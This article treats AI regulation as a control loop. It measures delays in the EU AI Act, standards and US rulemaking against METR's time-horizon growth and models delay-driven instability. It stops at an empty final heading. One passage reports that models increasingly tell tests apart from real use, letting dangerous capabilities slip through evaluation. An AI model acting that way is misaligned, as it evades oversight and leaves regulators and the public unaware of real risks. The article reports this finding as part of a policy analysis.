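# Control Latency in AI Regulation: When Rules Change More Slowly Than AI Capabilities

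## What does it mean to treat regulation as a control loop?

Control latency in AI regulation is the time between a change in AI systems and when a regulator's response takes effect on them. The idea comes from control engineering, which is used to design thermostats and autopilots. In control systems, a correct command can do harm if it comes late. Writers who apply the idea to government treat a legislature, agency or standards body as a controller that watches a process, acts to keep it within limits, and then watches again.

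Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give the example of compute thresholds. Some current rules base a developer's risk-management duties on how much computing power went into training its model. Developers have since found that a finished model gives better answers when it uses more computing power to produce them, a technique known as inference-time scaling. A threshold on training compute does not account for that gain. The passage's comparison of months with years is too imprecise for a regulator to work out how much delay is too much.

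### The parts of the loop

The thermostat is the usual example of a control loop. The room is the controlled process, the thermostat is the controller, and switching the heater on or off is the control action. A temperature sensor supplies the feedback. The controller also needs a model of the process, which is an internal record of the process's state and how it responds. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, observes that a simple thermostat's model may hold little more than the current and target temperatures, while the model needed to control air traffic is enormous. In both cases, the controller's actions depend on its model rather than directly on the process, so if the sensor sticks at 15 degrees, the heating stays on however hot the room gets.

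Control requires a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the system being controlled. For an AI regulator, the goal might be that no developer releases a system able to give novices real help with a biological weapon. The regulator acts through laws, standards, licences and fines, and observes through test results, incident reports, company disclosures and whistleblowers. Its model is what officials believe about what current systems can do, how developers build them, and how companies will respond to a rule. The compute threshold is based on the belief that capability follows training compute. Once that belief is out of date, officials can enforce the threshold perfectly and still miss the systems it was meant to catch.

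Unlike a thermostat, which someone sets to 20 degrees and leaves there, a regulator has a target that people keep arguing about and that an election can change partway through the loop.

### STAMP, STPA and the rule that comes too late

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, based her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on this loop. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to enforce its safety constraints, which are limits on its behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Traditional safety engineering looks for a chain of broken parts, but in STAMP an accident can happen even if every part worked exactly as its designers intended.

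The controls form a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below. In the general diagram for a regulated American industry, Leveson puts Congress and the state legislatures at the top. Below them come agencies, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts, then company management, then the people and machines that run the physical process. Legislation, standards and certification pass down the hierarchy, while accident reports, hearings and lobbying pass up it. Legislatures are therefore already controllers in Leveson's framework. Leveson does not conclude that safety always requires government regulation. In aviation, manufacturers do most of the safety work and the certifying authority oversees them.

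A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows what can happen when a controller's model of a process is out of date. Leveson analyses the case level by level in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Scientists had shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactors during a restart. The composition of the catalyst changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, and operators and designers still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Partly because they lacked resources, the Dutch regulators used their annual inspections to confirm that the company had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks, which was unlikely to expose a false belief about chemistry. The protective devices worked as designed until the pressure rose faster than they could handle.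 The regulator of a language model that its developer keeps improving seems to be in a similar position, but the model changes faster than the catalyst, which took years.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method for finding such problems before an accident. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and then work out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, here with an AI regulator as the controller:

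1. The controller does not provide an action that safety requires, or nobody follows it. No rule obliges a developer to test for help with weapons.
2. The controller provides an action that itself creates a hazard. A disclosure rule forces developers to publish details that attackers can use.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or out of order. A testing rule takes effect after the models that prompted it are in public use.
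4. The controller stops a safe action too soon or keeps it up too long. A compute threshold stays in force after developers have found other routes to the same capability.

A late rule is therefore a different problem from a missing rule or a bad one. A law can be unsafe because it takes effect too late, even if its text is excellent.

STPA then turns each unsafe action into a constraint, and when the unsafe action is acting too late, the constraint includes a time limit. Leveson gives the example of a high-energy power source behind a door, where the controller must cut the power within *x* milliseconds after someone opens the door. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* give a similar constraint for a chemical reactor, where the computer must open the cooling-water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. The deadline depends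 on how fast a person can reach in or how fast the reactor heats. A law requiring safety tests also has a deadline, even if no one writes it down, because it must be in force before the release of the first model it would have stopped. An engineer can calculate *x*, but a legislator has to estimate the deadline from a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do.

### Where the time goes

Hierarchies add their own delay because commands take time to travel down and feedback takes time to travel up. Leveson notes that standards "can take years to develop or change" and may therefore lag behind current practice. Different parts of the structure also change at different speeds, which she calls asynchronous evolution. For example, equipment had changed faster than the rules for using it when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The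 fighters had new jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the helicopters' older radios could not receive. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft types for which they should switch to the older radio mode, but the Black Hawk was not on it.

Leveson gives two usual remedies. One is to hand responsibility to lower levels, which get their information sooner. The other is feedforward, which means acting on a forecast instead of waiting for the deviation to show. Both have counterparts in government, and both require knowing where the time goes. Control latency has four parts:

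*control latency = observation + decision + actuation + effect*

The observation delay runs from when a change occurs until the controller knows about it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could pass through testing unnoticed. The delay would include all the time that capability went undetected.

The decision stage runs from knowing about a problem to adopting a response. For example, officials may already accept that training-compute thresholds miss the gains from inference-time scaling, but they still have to agree on a replacement, consult the companies about it and put it to a vote.

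Actuation runs from a rule's adoption until it becomes binding and changes what people do. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that, after an amendment in July 2026, the core duties for one class of high-risk systems apply from December 2027 and those for another from August 2028.

The effect delay is the time between a change in behaviour and a change in outcome. It is very long for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Even if a rule changed every developer's next release overnight, the old copies could keep running for years.

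The sum is a simplification because its parts can overlap. Companies sometimes comply before they must, and an agency can start drafting while the evidence is still coming in. But it shows how much a saving in one part reduces the total delay. An agency that cuts three months from its deliberations has achieved little if its rules then take three years to become binding.

Regulators can shorten some parts of the delay only by accepting less accurate information. In Ontario's drinking-water system, another of Leveson's cases, a chlorine reading gives a quick hint of contamination, while laboratory analysis of water samples is more accurate but takes longer. AI regulators face the same tradeoff. Benchmark scores are available quickly, but Bengio and colleagues find that they do not reliably predict how a system behaves in real use. Learning that requires real deployments and takes time.

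The shape of a delay matters as well as its length. With a pure delay, which engineers also call dead time, the response *y(t)* does not change until a time *τ* after the command *u(t)* changes, and then it matches the command in full, so *y(t) = u(t − τ)*. With a gradual lag, the response begins at once and moves towards its final value over time. The simplest version is *T dy/dt = u − y*, where *T* is the time constant. After a sudden change in the command, 63 per cent of the response has occurred by time *T* and about 95 per cent by *3T*.

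An application date is close to a pure delay, since the whole duty takes effect on a single day. The replacement of old models by compliant ones is a gradual lag. A gradual lag is easier to manage because the controller sees part of the response early and can ease off. During a pure delay the controller sees no response and may be tempted to conclude that the action failed and push harder. Leveson writes that in both cases the controller must predict when an action will be needed and, when feedback is slow, when an earlier action has taken effect.

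### Liu's three lags

Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied-AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, proposes a different division of the delay. Embodied AI means AI in machines that act physically, such as warehouse robots. Liu defines governance lag as the delay and mismatch in capability between a measurable change in the deployment of these machines and an institutional response that can deal with the consequences. He splits it into three lags and proposes indicators for each.

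| Lag | What comes late | Liu's proposed indicators | Nearest part of control latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Reliable sight of deployment and its effects on work | How often and how promptly firms report; share of deployments under standardised disclosure | Observation |
| Institutional | A substantive response to a verified signal | Time from verified signal to regulatory review, retraining, competition action or similar | Decision, and some of actuation |
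| Distributive | Help for the workers and regions that lose | Time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional jobs to delivery of support | None; a separate loop, acting on the losses |

The observational lag is the most concrete. Robots in a warehouse may take over internal transport while people continue picking and packing. Because the workers keep their jobs, employment figures stay the same even though the work and the demand for it have changed. The usual robot statistics do not help much. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but this figure does not separate robots running general AI models from older machines, or show which tasks either kind has taken over from people.

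For Liu, a new enforceable obligation ends an institutional lag, as does support that actually reaches people, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Liu also counts the opening of a formal regulatory or competition review, which seems too generous. An agency that opened a review within a month and issued its rule four years later could have an institutional lag of one month but a control latency of more than four years.

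Liu's insistence on coverage does add something, though. An institution can respond quickly to every deployment it sees and still be far behind if it sees only a small share of them, and a latency figure alone would not show this. The scheme is still a proposal. Liu has not yet measured the lags and says there is little direct data on the deployment of general-model robots.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

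Lawyers called this the pacing problem long before the current AI systems existed. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, citing the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that describing law and technology as being in a race treats both as things at a measurable stage of progress, and that nobody has explained why this is appropriate. She agrees that new technology often creates legal problems, but attributes them to the new kinds of conduct it makes possible. Railways and in vitro fertilisation raised legal questions, for example, while the electric can opener did not. The problems take four forms: a new activity may need its own law, it may be unclear how existing law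 applies, an existing rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared.

Treating regulation as a control loop can put too much emphasis on the legislature's speed. Courts can often settle how a law applies in an uncertain case without a new statute, so that speed may not matter. Latency also measures only how long a correction takes, not whether it is the right one. If a compute threshold covers too little because it misses capability gains at inference time, a legislature could rewrite it in a week and still draw it badly.

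The Collingridge dilemma is older than the pacing problem, and people often confuse the two. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma is that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later loss of control to constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

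A faster regulator would escape the pacing problem, at least in part, but not Collingridge's dilemma. In a technology's first years, even a regulator that could pass any law in an afternoon would not know which law to pass. In control terms, the regulator has poor feedback and a poor model early on, and later each control action changes the process less. Latency makes the dilemma worse because, by the time a rule takes effect, evidence that arrived in time to be useful may be stale and the regulator may have lost its leverage.

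The control-loop description adds a quantity to these older accounts. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *D* months and control latency is *L* months. The measure then grows by a factor of *2^(L/D)* before the response has its effect. With a doubling time of six months and a latency of two years, the rule applies to systems that score sixteen times higher on the measure than those that prompted it. With a doubling time of four years, the factor is about 1.4 and the same legislature looks adequate, so neither speed means much without the other. Bennett Moses's warning still applies to the choice of scale, since a system that can complete tasks sixteen times longer is not necessarily sixteen times as dangerous. *L* is also defined only for a particular change and a particular response to it.

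The pacing problem implies only that the law will be late, but treating regulation as a control loop adds predictions about what happens next. A controller working from old information will tend to keep correcting after the need has gone, which engineers call overshoot. If the delay is long enough and the response strong enough, the corrections make the swings grow instead of die out. Control theory therefore implies that a late regulator who reacts forcefully can do worse than a late regulator who reacts mildly, a claim about institutions that could turn out to be false.

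## How long does regulation take, and how fast does AI change?

Calculating the growth factor *2^(L/D)* requires measuring control latency, *L*, and doubling time, *D*. *L* is easier to measure because legislatures and agencies date their documents. But those documents rarely record when officials first noticed a problem, so measuring from a formal proposal leaves out most of the observation delay. *D* depends on what people choose to count.

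### The AI Act in dates

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a single text. Their changes included a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, 39 months after the proposal, and entered into force on 1 August.

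Almost nobody had to comply when the law entered into force, because the legislators had given each group of rules its own application date. In 2026 they moved some of those dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines for them |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement |
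| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as sorting CVs or scoring exams (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (originally 2 August 2027) |

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. (European Parliament Research puts the adoption on 29 May, which conflicts with the Official Journal.) The regulation was published on 24 July and took effect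 on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk duties would have started.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. She counts seventeen months of postponement for the first high-risk group, although August 2026 to December 2027 is sixteen. Her complaint seems fair for the high-risk rules, since companies face much the same duties later. But the ninth ban is new. Legislators wrote it in response to "nudification" apps, which had spread since they adopted the original Act, and it started to apply little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package, which is quick for AI regulation.

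For the first high-risk group, the EU's decision took 39 months, from proposal to publication. Actuation will take another 41 months, from publication to December 2027, instead of the 25 in the original timetable. The total is 80 months, or 88 for AI inside regulated products, and more than half of that time comes after the decision.

Some of the effect will come later still. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption may not last long for software that its developer keeps updating, but it gives companies a reason to avoid changing old designs.

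### The wait for standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as adequate accuracy and risk management, are fairly general. Engineers get the detail from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Without the standard, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and the authorities may disagree.

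In May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still working on the text of the law, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. The deadline was April 2025, 23 months later. They missed it, and also missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set when it revised the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The other standards were still in development.

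So the original high-risk duties were a week from applying when none of the standards existed. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Union cites both the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their own authorities as reasons for postponing the duties. The Commission had tried to save time by running two stages in parallel, but the slower one still delayed the other. Parliament and the Council can vote to change an application date, but the technical standards still have to be written.

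The standards process for general-purpose models has not begun. As of October 2026, the Commission had issued no request for standards and instead pointed developers to a code of practice. The code helps developers comply, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity. If the Commission sent a request now and the first standard took as long as the last one did, it would arrive in the spring of 2030.

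Even the faster steps can take months. When national authorities ask the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to act against a system that only the Office may supervise, it has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

### Rulemaking in the United States

Most binding federal rules in the United States come from agencies, using powers Congress has given them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual process, called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, accepts written comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Under a 1993 executive order, the White House also reviews significant rules for up to 90 days before each publication. With a 60-day comment period, these periods add up to about nine months.

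Rules take much longer in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 of them in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, with the quickest taking about one year and the slowest nearly 14. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. Those took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

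Neither average describes federal rulemaking as a whole. GAO chose its sixteen rules as case studies. The workplace figures cover three decades of rules from one agency, and courts demand more evidence from that agency than from most. But both studies probably understate control latency. They count only finished rules, so a rule abandoned after ten years does not appear. They also measure only until the agency issues the final rule, which may be well before anyone has to comply.

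The ossification thesis, which the legal scholar Thomas McGarity set out in an influential 1992 article, is one explanation for why a nine-month procedure takes four years, or seven. McGarity argued that courts, Congress and successive presidents had each added, over the decades, to what an agency must analyse and justify before it can act. An agency that expects a lawsuit answers every objection at length and commissions another study in case a judge asks for one. On this view, rulemaking has become so difficult that agencies avoid it or turn to informal guidance, which is not binding. GAO's findings on workplace safety give the thesis some support. Experts and officials blamed the added procedures and strict court review, but they also blamed the agency's shifting priorities, which are not part of the thesis.

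Political scientists and lawyers who looked for ossification in larger samples found little clear evidence of it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), concluded that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from acting, or in most cases from acting in reasonable time. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examines the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990 and finds mixed and relatively weak evidence that ossification is a serious or widespread problem. Richard Pierce replied in the same law review that ossification is real. He objected that most of the rules in such a count are minor, while the thesis concerns the few that are expensive and fiercely contested.

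Both sides may be right about the rules they studied. A duty to test frontier AI models would be expensive and contested, so GAO's long durations are probably a better guide to it than the Interior Department's routine rulemaking. But procedure would not necessarily be the cause of the delay. In the EU, the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus went through the same ordinary legislative procedure, yet the Act took 39 months from proposal to publication and the Omnibus, which amended it, took eight. The comparison is rough, because the amendment was a far smaller job and the institutions faced a deadline they had set themselves. Still, the procedure they shared cannot account for most of the difference. If disagreement and the difficulty of the subject cause much of the delay, a regulator that cuts procedural steps will save less time than it hopes.

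### What a time horizon measures

The most quoted figure for how fast AI changes comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, based on how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*. The curve is logistic, and if it uses the logarithm of *t* it has the form

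*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t = h* the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That is 4.75 doublings in twenty months, or one every 4.2 months. This is slightly slower than METR's figure, but it is only a rough check because the two endpoints come from different task sets.

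A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also does not mean that the model does half of each task. METR found that GPT-5, when its horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

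The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, and the people whose times METR uses start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but quite different horizons. A regulator can therefore generalize the growth rate from one field to another more reliably than the length of the horizon.

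The data are weakest for long tasks. In METR (2026), a January revision of the method, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and METR had estimated the rest. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and the strongest models were approaching that length.

### How far to trust 3.6 months

Uncertainty about the human times affects the doubling time much less than it affects the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with those times as uncertain estimates instead of known quantities. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed at a task would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less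 than 10 per cent in every variation.

If every human time in the data were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind that METR's published data cannot rule out. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

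Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It mostly does, but the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before 2025 was easier to achieve because the best models were still passing through the flat range. Today's models are well beyond it, and further doublings should be more nearly equal in difficulty, at least up to the length of the longest tasks tested.

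Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. If so, "tenfold" can only mean tenfold in human task time. This doesn't settle whether regulators should track human task time.

### Other measures of pace

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined several measures of AI progress and found acceleration in three. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which developers reward a model's successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a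 benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models tackle without external tools, although it had too little early data to rule one out. A regulator worried about hacking therefore has good reason to use the faster figures, while one that supervises exam scoring might reasonably use slower ones.

The interval between releases avoids the problem of scale, because measuring it requires only release dates. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. METR's records suggest a similar pace at OpenAI. METR added GPT-5 to its list in August 2025, and by the time it updated the list in May 2026, about nine months later, OpenAI had released five more versions, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. At one release every two and a half months, a developer would have released fifteen models while the EU was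 turning its proposal into a published law.

Not every release is a large advance, and the size of each advance is hard to estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the time horizon at about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

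Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge the pace of AI progress as it happens. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January forecast, though the two are not strictly comparable because METR's tasks are new and harder. A regulator trying to act on her forecasts would have had to choose between her January estimate and her March revision.

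METR itself needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and the gap before it publishes is often longer. In its spring 2026 list, three recent models had no horizon yet. This delay is much shorter than a four-year rulemaking, but it is part of the observation delay, and everyone else is waiting for METR's measurement.

### Delay counted in doublings

If the doubling time *D* is METR's 3.6 months, a delay *L* of twelve months contains 3.33 doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of *2^(L/D)*, or about tenfold. If *D* is off by up to 10 per cent, the growth could be anywhere from about eightfold to thirteenfold.

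The formula can also be rearranged to give the time a regulator has to act. A regulator that can tolerate growth by a factor *F* has *L = D · log₂F* months. If a rule still makes sense for systems with four times the horizon of those the regulator studied, the regulator has 7.2 months, which is less than the eight months the Digital Omnibus took.

The table applies the conversion to the durations above. Each row shows how much the horizon would grow during a process of that length if the doubling time stayed constant. One column uses METR's current rate, and the other uses the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

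| Process | Months | At 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's time limit for answering a national request | 4 | 0.6 doublings, ×1.5 | 1.1 doublings, ×2.2 |
| Digital Omnibus, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 1.1 doublings, ×2.2 | 2.2 doublings, ×4.7 |
| Fastest US workplace safety standard, 1981–2010 | 15 | 2.1 doublings, ×4.4 | 4.2 doublings, ×18 |
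| EU standards, request to original deadline | 23 | 3.3 doublings, ×10 | 6.4 doublings, ×84 |
| AI Act, proposal to publication | 39 | 5.6 doublings, ×48 | 10.8 doublings, ×1,800 |
| First EU harmonised standard, request to publication | 41 | 5.9 doublings, ×58 | 11.4 doublings, ×2,700 |
| Average of GAO's sixteen US rules | 48 | 6.9 doublings, ×120 | 13.3 doublings, ×10,000 |
| AI Act, proposal to first high-risk duties | 80 | 11.4 doublings, ×2,800 | 22.2 doublings, ×4.9 million |

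The same calculation applies to the postponement of the first high-risk group. Sixteen months is 4.4 doublings at the current rate, so the duties will first apply to systems with about 22 times the horizon of those they would have covered in August 2026. Many of these systems sort CVs or score exams and may never use the full ability of the newest models, so for them the factor of 22 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

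The largest numbers in the right-hand column are not reliable as predictions. Increasing 27 hours by a factor of 10,000 gives 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work. No one could time a person on such a task, and METR already has trouble with tasks that take a day or two. Small errors also compound. If the doubling time is 10 per cent longer or shorter, the four-year factor of 10,000 becomes about 4,500 or 29,000. A regulator starting a four-year rulemaking today therefore does not know what kind of system its rule will apply to, and it would be a mistake to fit the rule closely to current models.

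A different error is to apply the current rate to past years, which overstates growth because the horizon's doubling time has been shrinking. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The AI Act's 39 months from proposal to publication fell almost entirely in the slower period. At 210 days per doubling up to the end of 2023 and 185 days after that, the horizon doubled 5.7 times over those months, growing about fiftyfold. The 1,800 in the table's right-hand column is the factor by which it would grow if the same 39 months started now.

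## When does delay make a control loop unstable?

A rule that takes effect after four doublings will apply to systems quite unlike those that prompted it, but it may still do some good. For simple control loops, engineers can determine exactly whether a late regulator will make things worse than no regulator at all. The answer depends on how strongly the controller responds and on how the process behaves without intervention. A loop is unstable if deviations from the target grow, or swing ever wider, instead of dying out.

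### Acting on an old report

Let *x* be the deviation, the distance between where a process is and where the regulator wants it. For example, *x* might be the number of unsafe AI products on the market beyond what the regulator will accept. Each month the regulator acts to remove a share *b* of the deviation. This share is the gain, or the strength of the response. If *b* is 0.1 and the regulator's information is current, a deviation of 100 falls by about 10 in the first month and about 9 in the second, and it keeps shrinking towards zero without passing it.

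Now suppose that each month's action reflects the deviation as it stood *L* months earlier. Then

*dx/dt = −b · x(t − L)*

where *dx/dt* is the speed at which the deviation changes. In this equation the process has no tendency of its own, so if the regulator does nothing, the deviation stays where it is. It also doesn't matter whether the months go on observing, deciding or bringing a rule into force. As the engineering course notes *Delay and delay margin* explain, delays at different points in a loop of this kind add up to a single delay.

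Suppose the delay is ten months and the deviation has stood at 100 for the past year. For the first ten months every report shows 100, so the regulator removes 10 a month, and by month 10 the deviation is zero. But the report that reaches the regulator in month 10 describes month 0 and still shows 100. The regulator keeps removing 10 a month, then less as newer reports come in, and stops only in month 20, when the report from month 10 shows zero. Over those ten unnecessary months it removes 5 a month on average, which leaves the process 50 below the target. If the target was an acceptable level of risk, the regulator is now holding back products it would have been willing to allow. Its reports will soon show this, and it will relax the rules, but again too late.

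The table follows the deviation for four different delays, with *b* at 0.1 throughout.

| Month | No delay | 3-month delay | 10-month delay | 20-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 37 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 5 | −50 | −100 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | −17 | −150 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 21 | −100 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 33 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 167 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 204 |

The deviation disappears faster with a three-month delay than with none. Old reports show a larger deviation than actually remains, so the regulator corrects slightly more than it intended, and at this gain the extra correction helps. With a ten-month delay the process overshoots, but each swing is about half the size of the one before. With a twenty-month delay the swings reach 150, then 208, then 287, whereas the deviation would have stayed at 100 if the regulator had done nothing.

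### The two thresholds

Stability depends on the gain multiplied by the delay, *bL*. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the loop behaves as this product rises. Up to 1/e (about 0.37), the deviation returns smoothly to zero. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it repeatedly overshoots zero, but the swings die out. At exactly π/2, the swings can continue forever at the same size, and above π/2 they grow. If *b* is 0.1 per month, the return is smooth for delays up to 3.7 months, and the swings grow for delays over 15.7 months.

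Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both thresholds with elementary mathematics, having found them stated in the literature without a derivation. For the smooth return, suppose that the deviation shrinks at a steady percentage rate *a*, so that *x = e^(−at)*. Putting this into the equation gives *a = b · e^(aL)*, which rearranges to

*aL · e^(−aL) = bL*

The left side is 0.30 when *aL* is 0.5, peaks at 1/e (about 0.37) when *aL* is 1, and falls to 0.27 when *aL* is 2. If *bL* is larger than 1/e, no value of *a* solves the equation, so a smooth return is impossible.

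For the other threshold, suppose that the deviation swings like a pendulum and the swings neither grow nor shrink. A swinging quantity moves fastest at the middle and stops for an instant at each end, so its speed and position are a quarter of a cycle apart. In this loop, the speed depends on the position *L* months ago, so steady swings require *L* to be a quarter of a cycle. The gain must then satisfy *bL = π/2*. At this threshold, the regulator receives the report of the largest deviation just as the process crosses the target, and so pushes hardest when no correction is needed.

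A full swing at this threshold therefore takes four times the delay. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives this result from the same equation for the angle of a root. In the example with *b* at 0.1, one swing would last 63 months. For a regulator with a two-year delay, a swing would last about eight years, and many of the officials who wrote the first rule might be gone before anyone recognised the pattern.

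The equation also describes how animals chase moving targets. *Echolocating Bats Use a Nearly Time-Optimal Strategy to Intercept Prey* estimates the gain and delay with which bats steer towards insects, and their product stays below the π/2 limit. Wang notes that the 1/e condition has appeared in studies of pursuit by houseflies and tiger beetles.

### Why a slow regulator should respond gently

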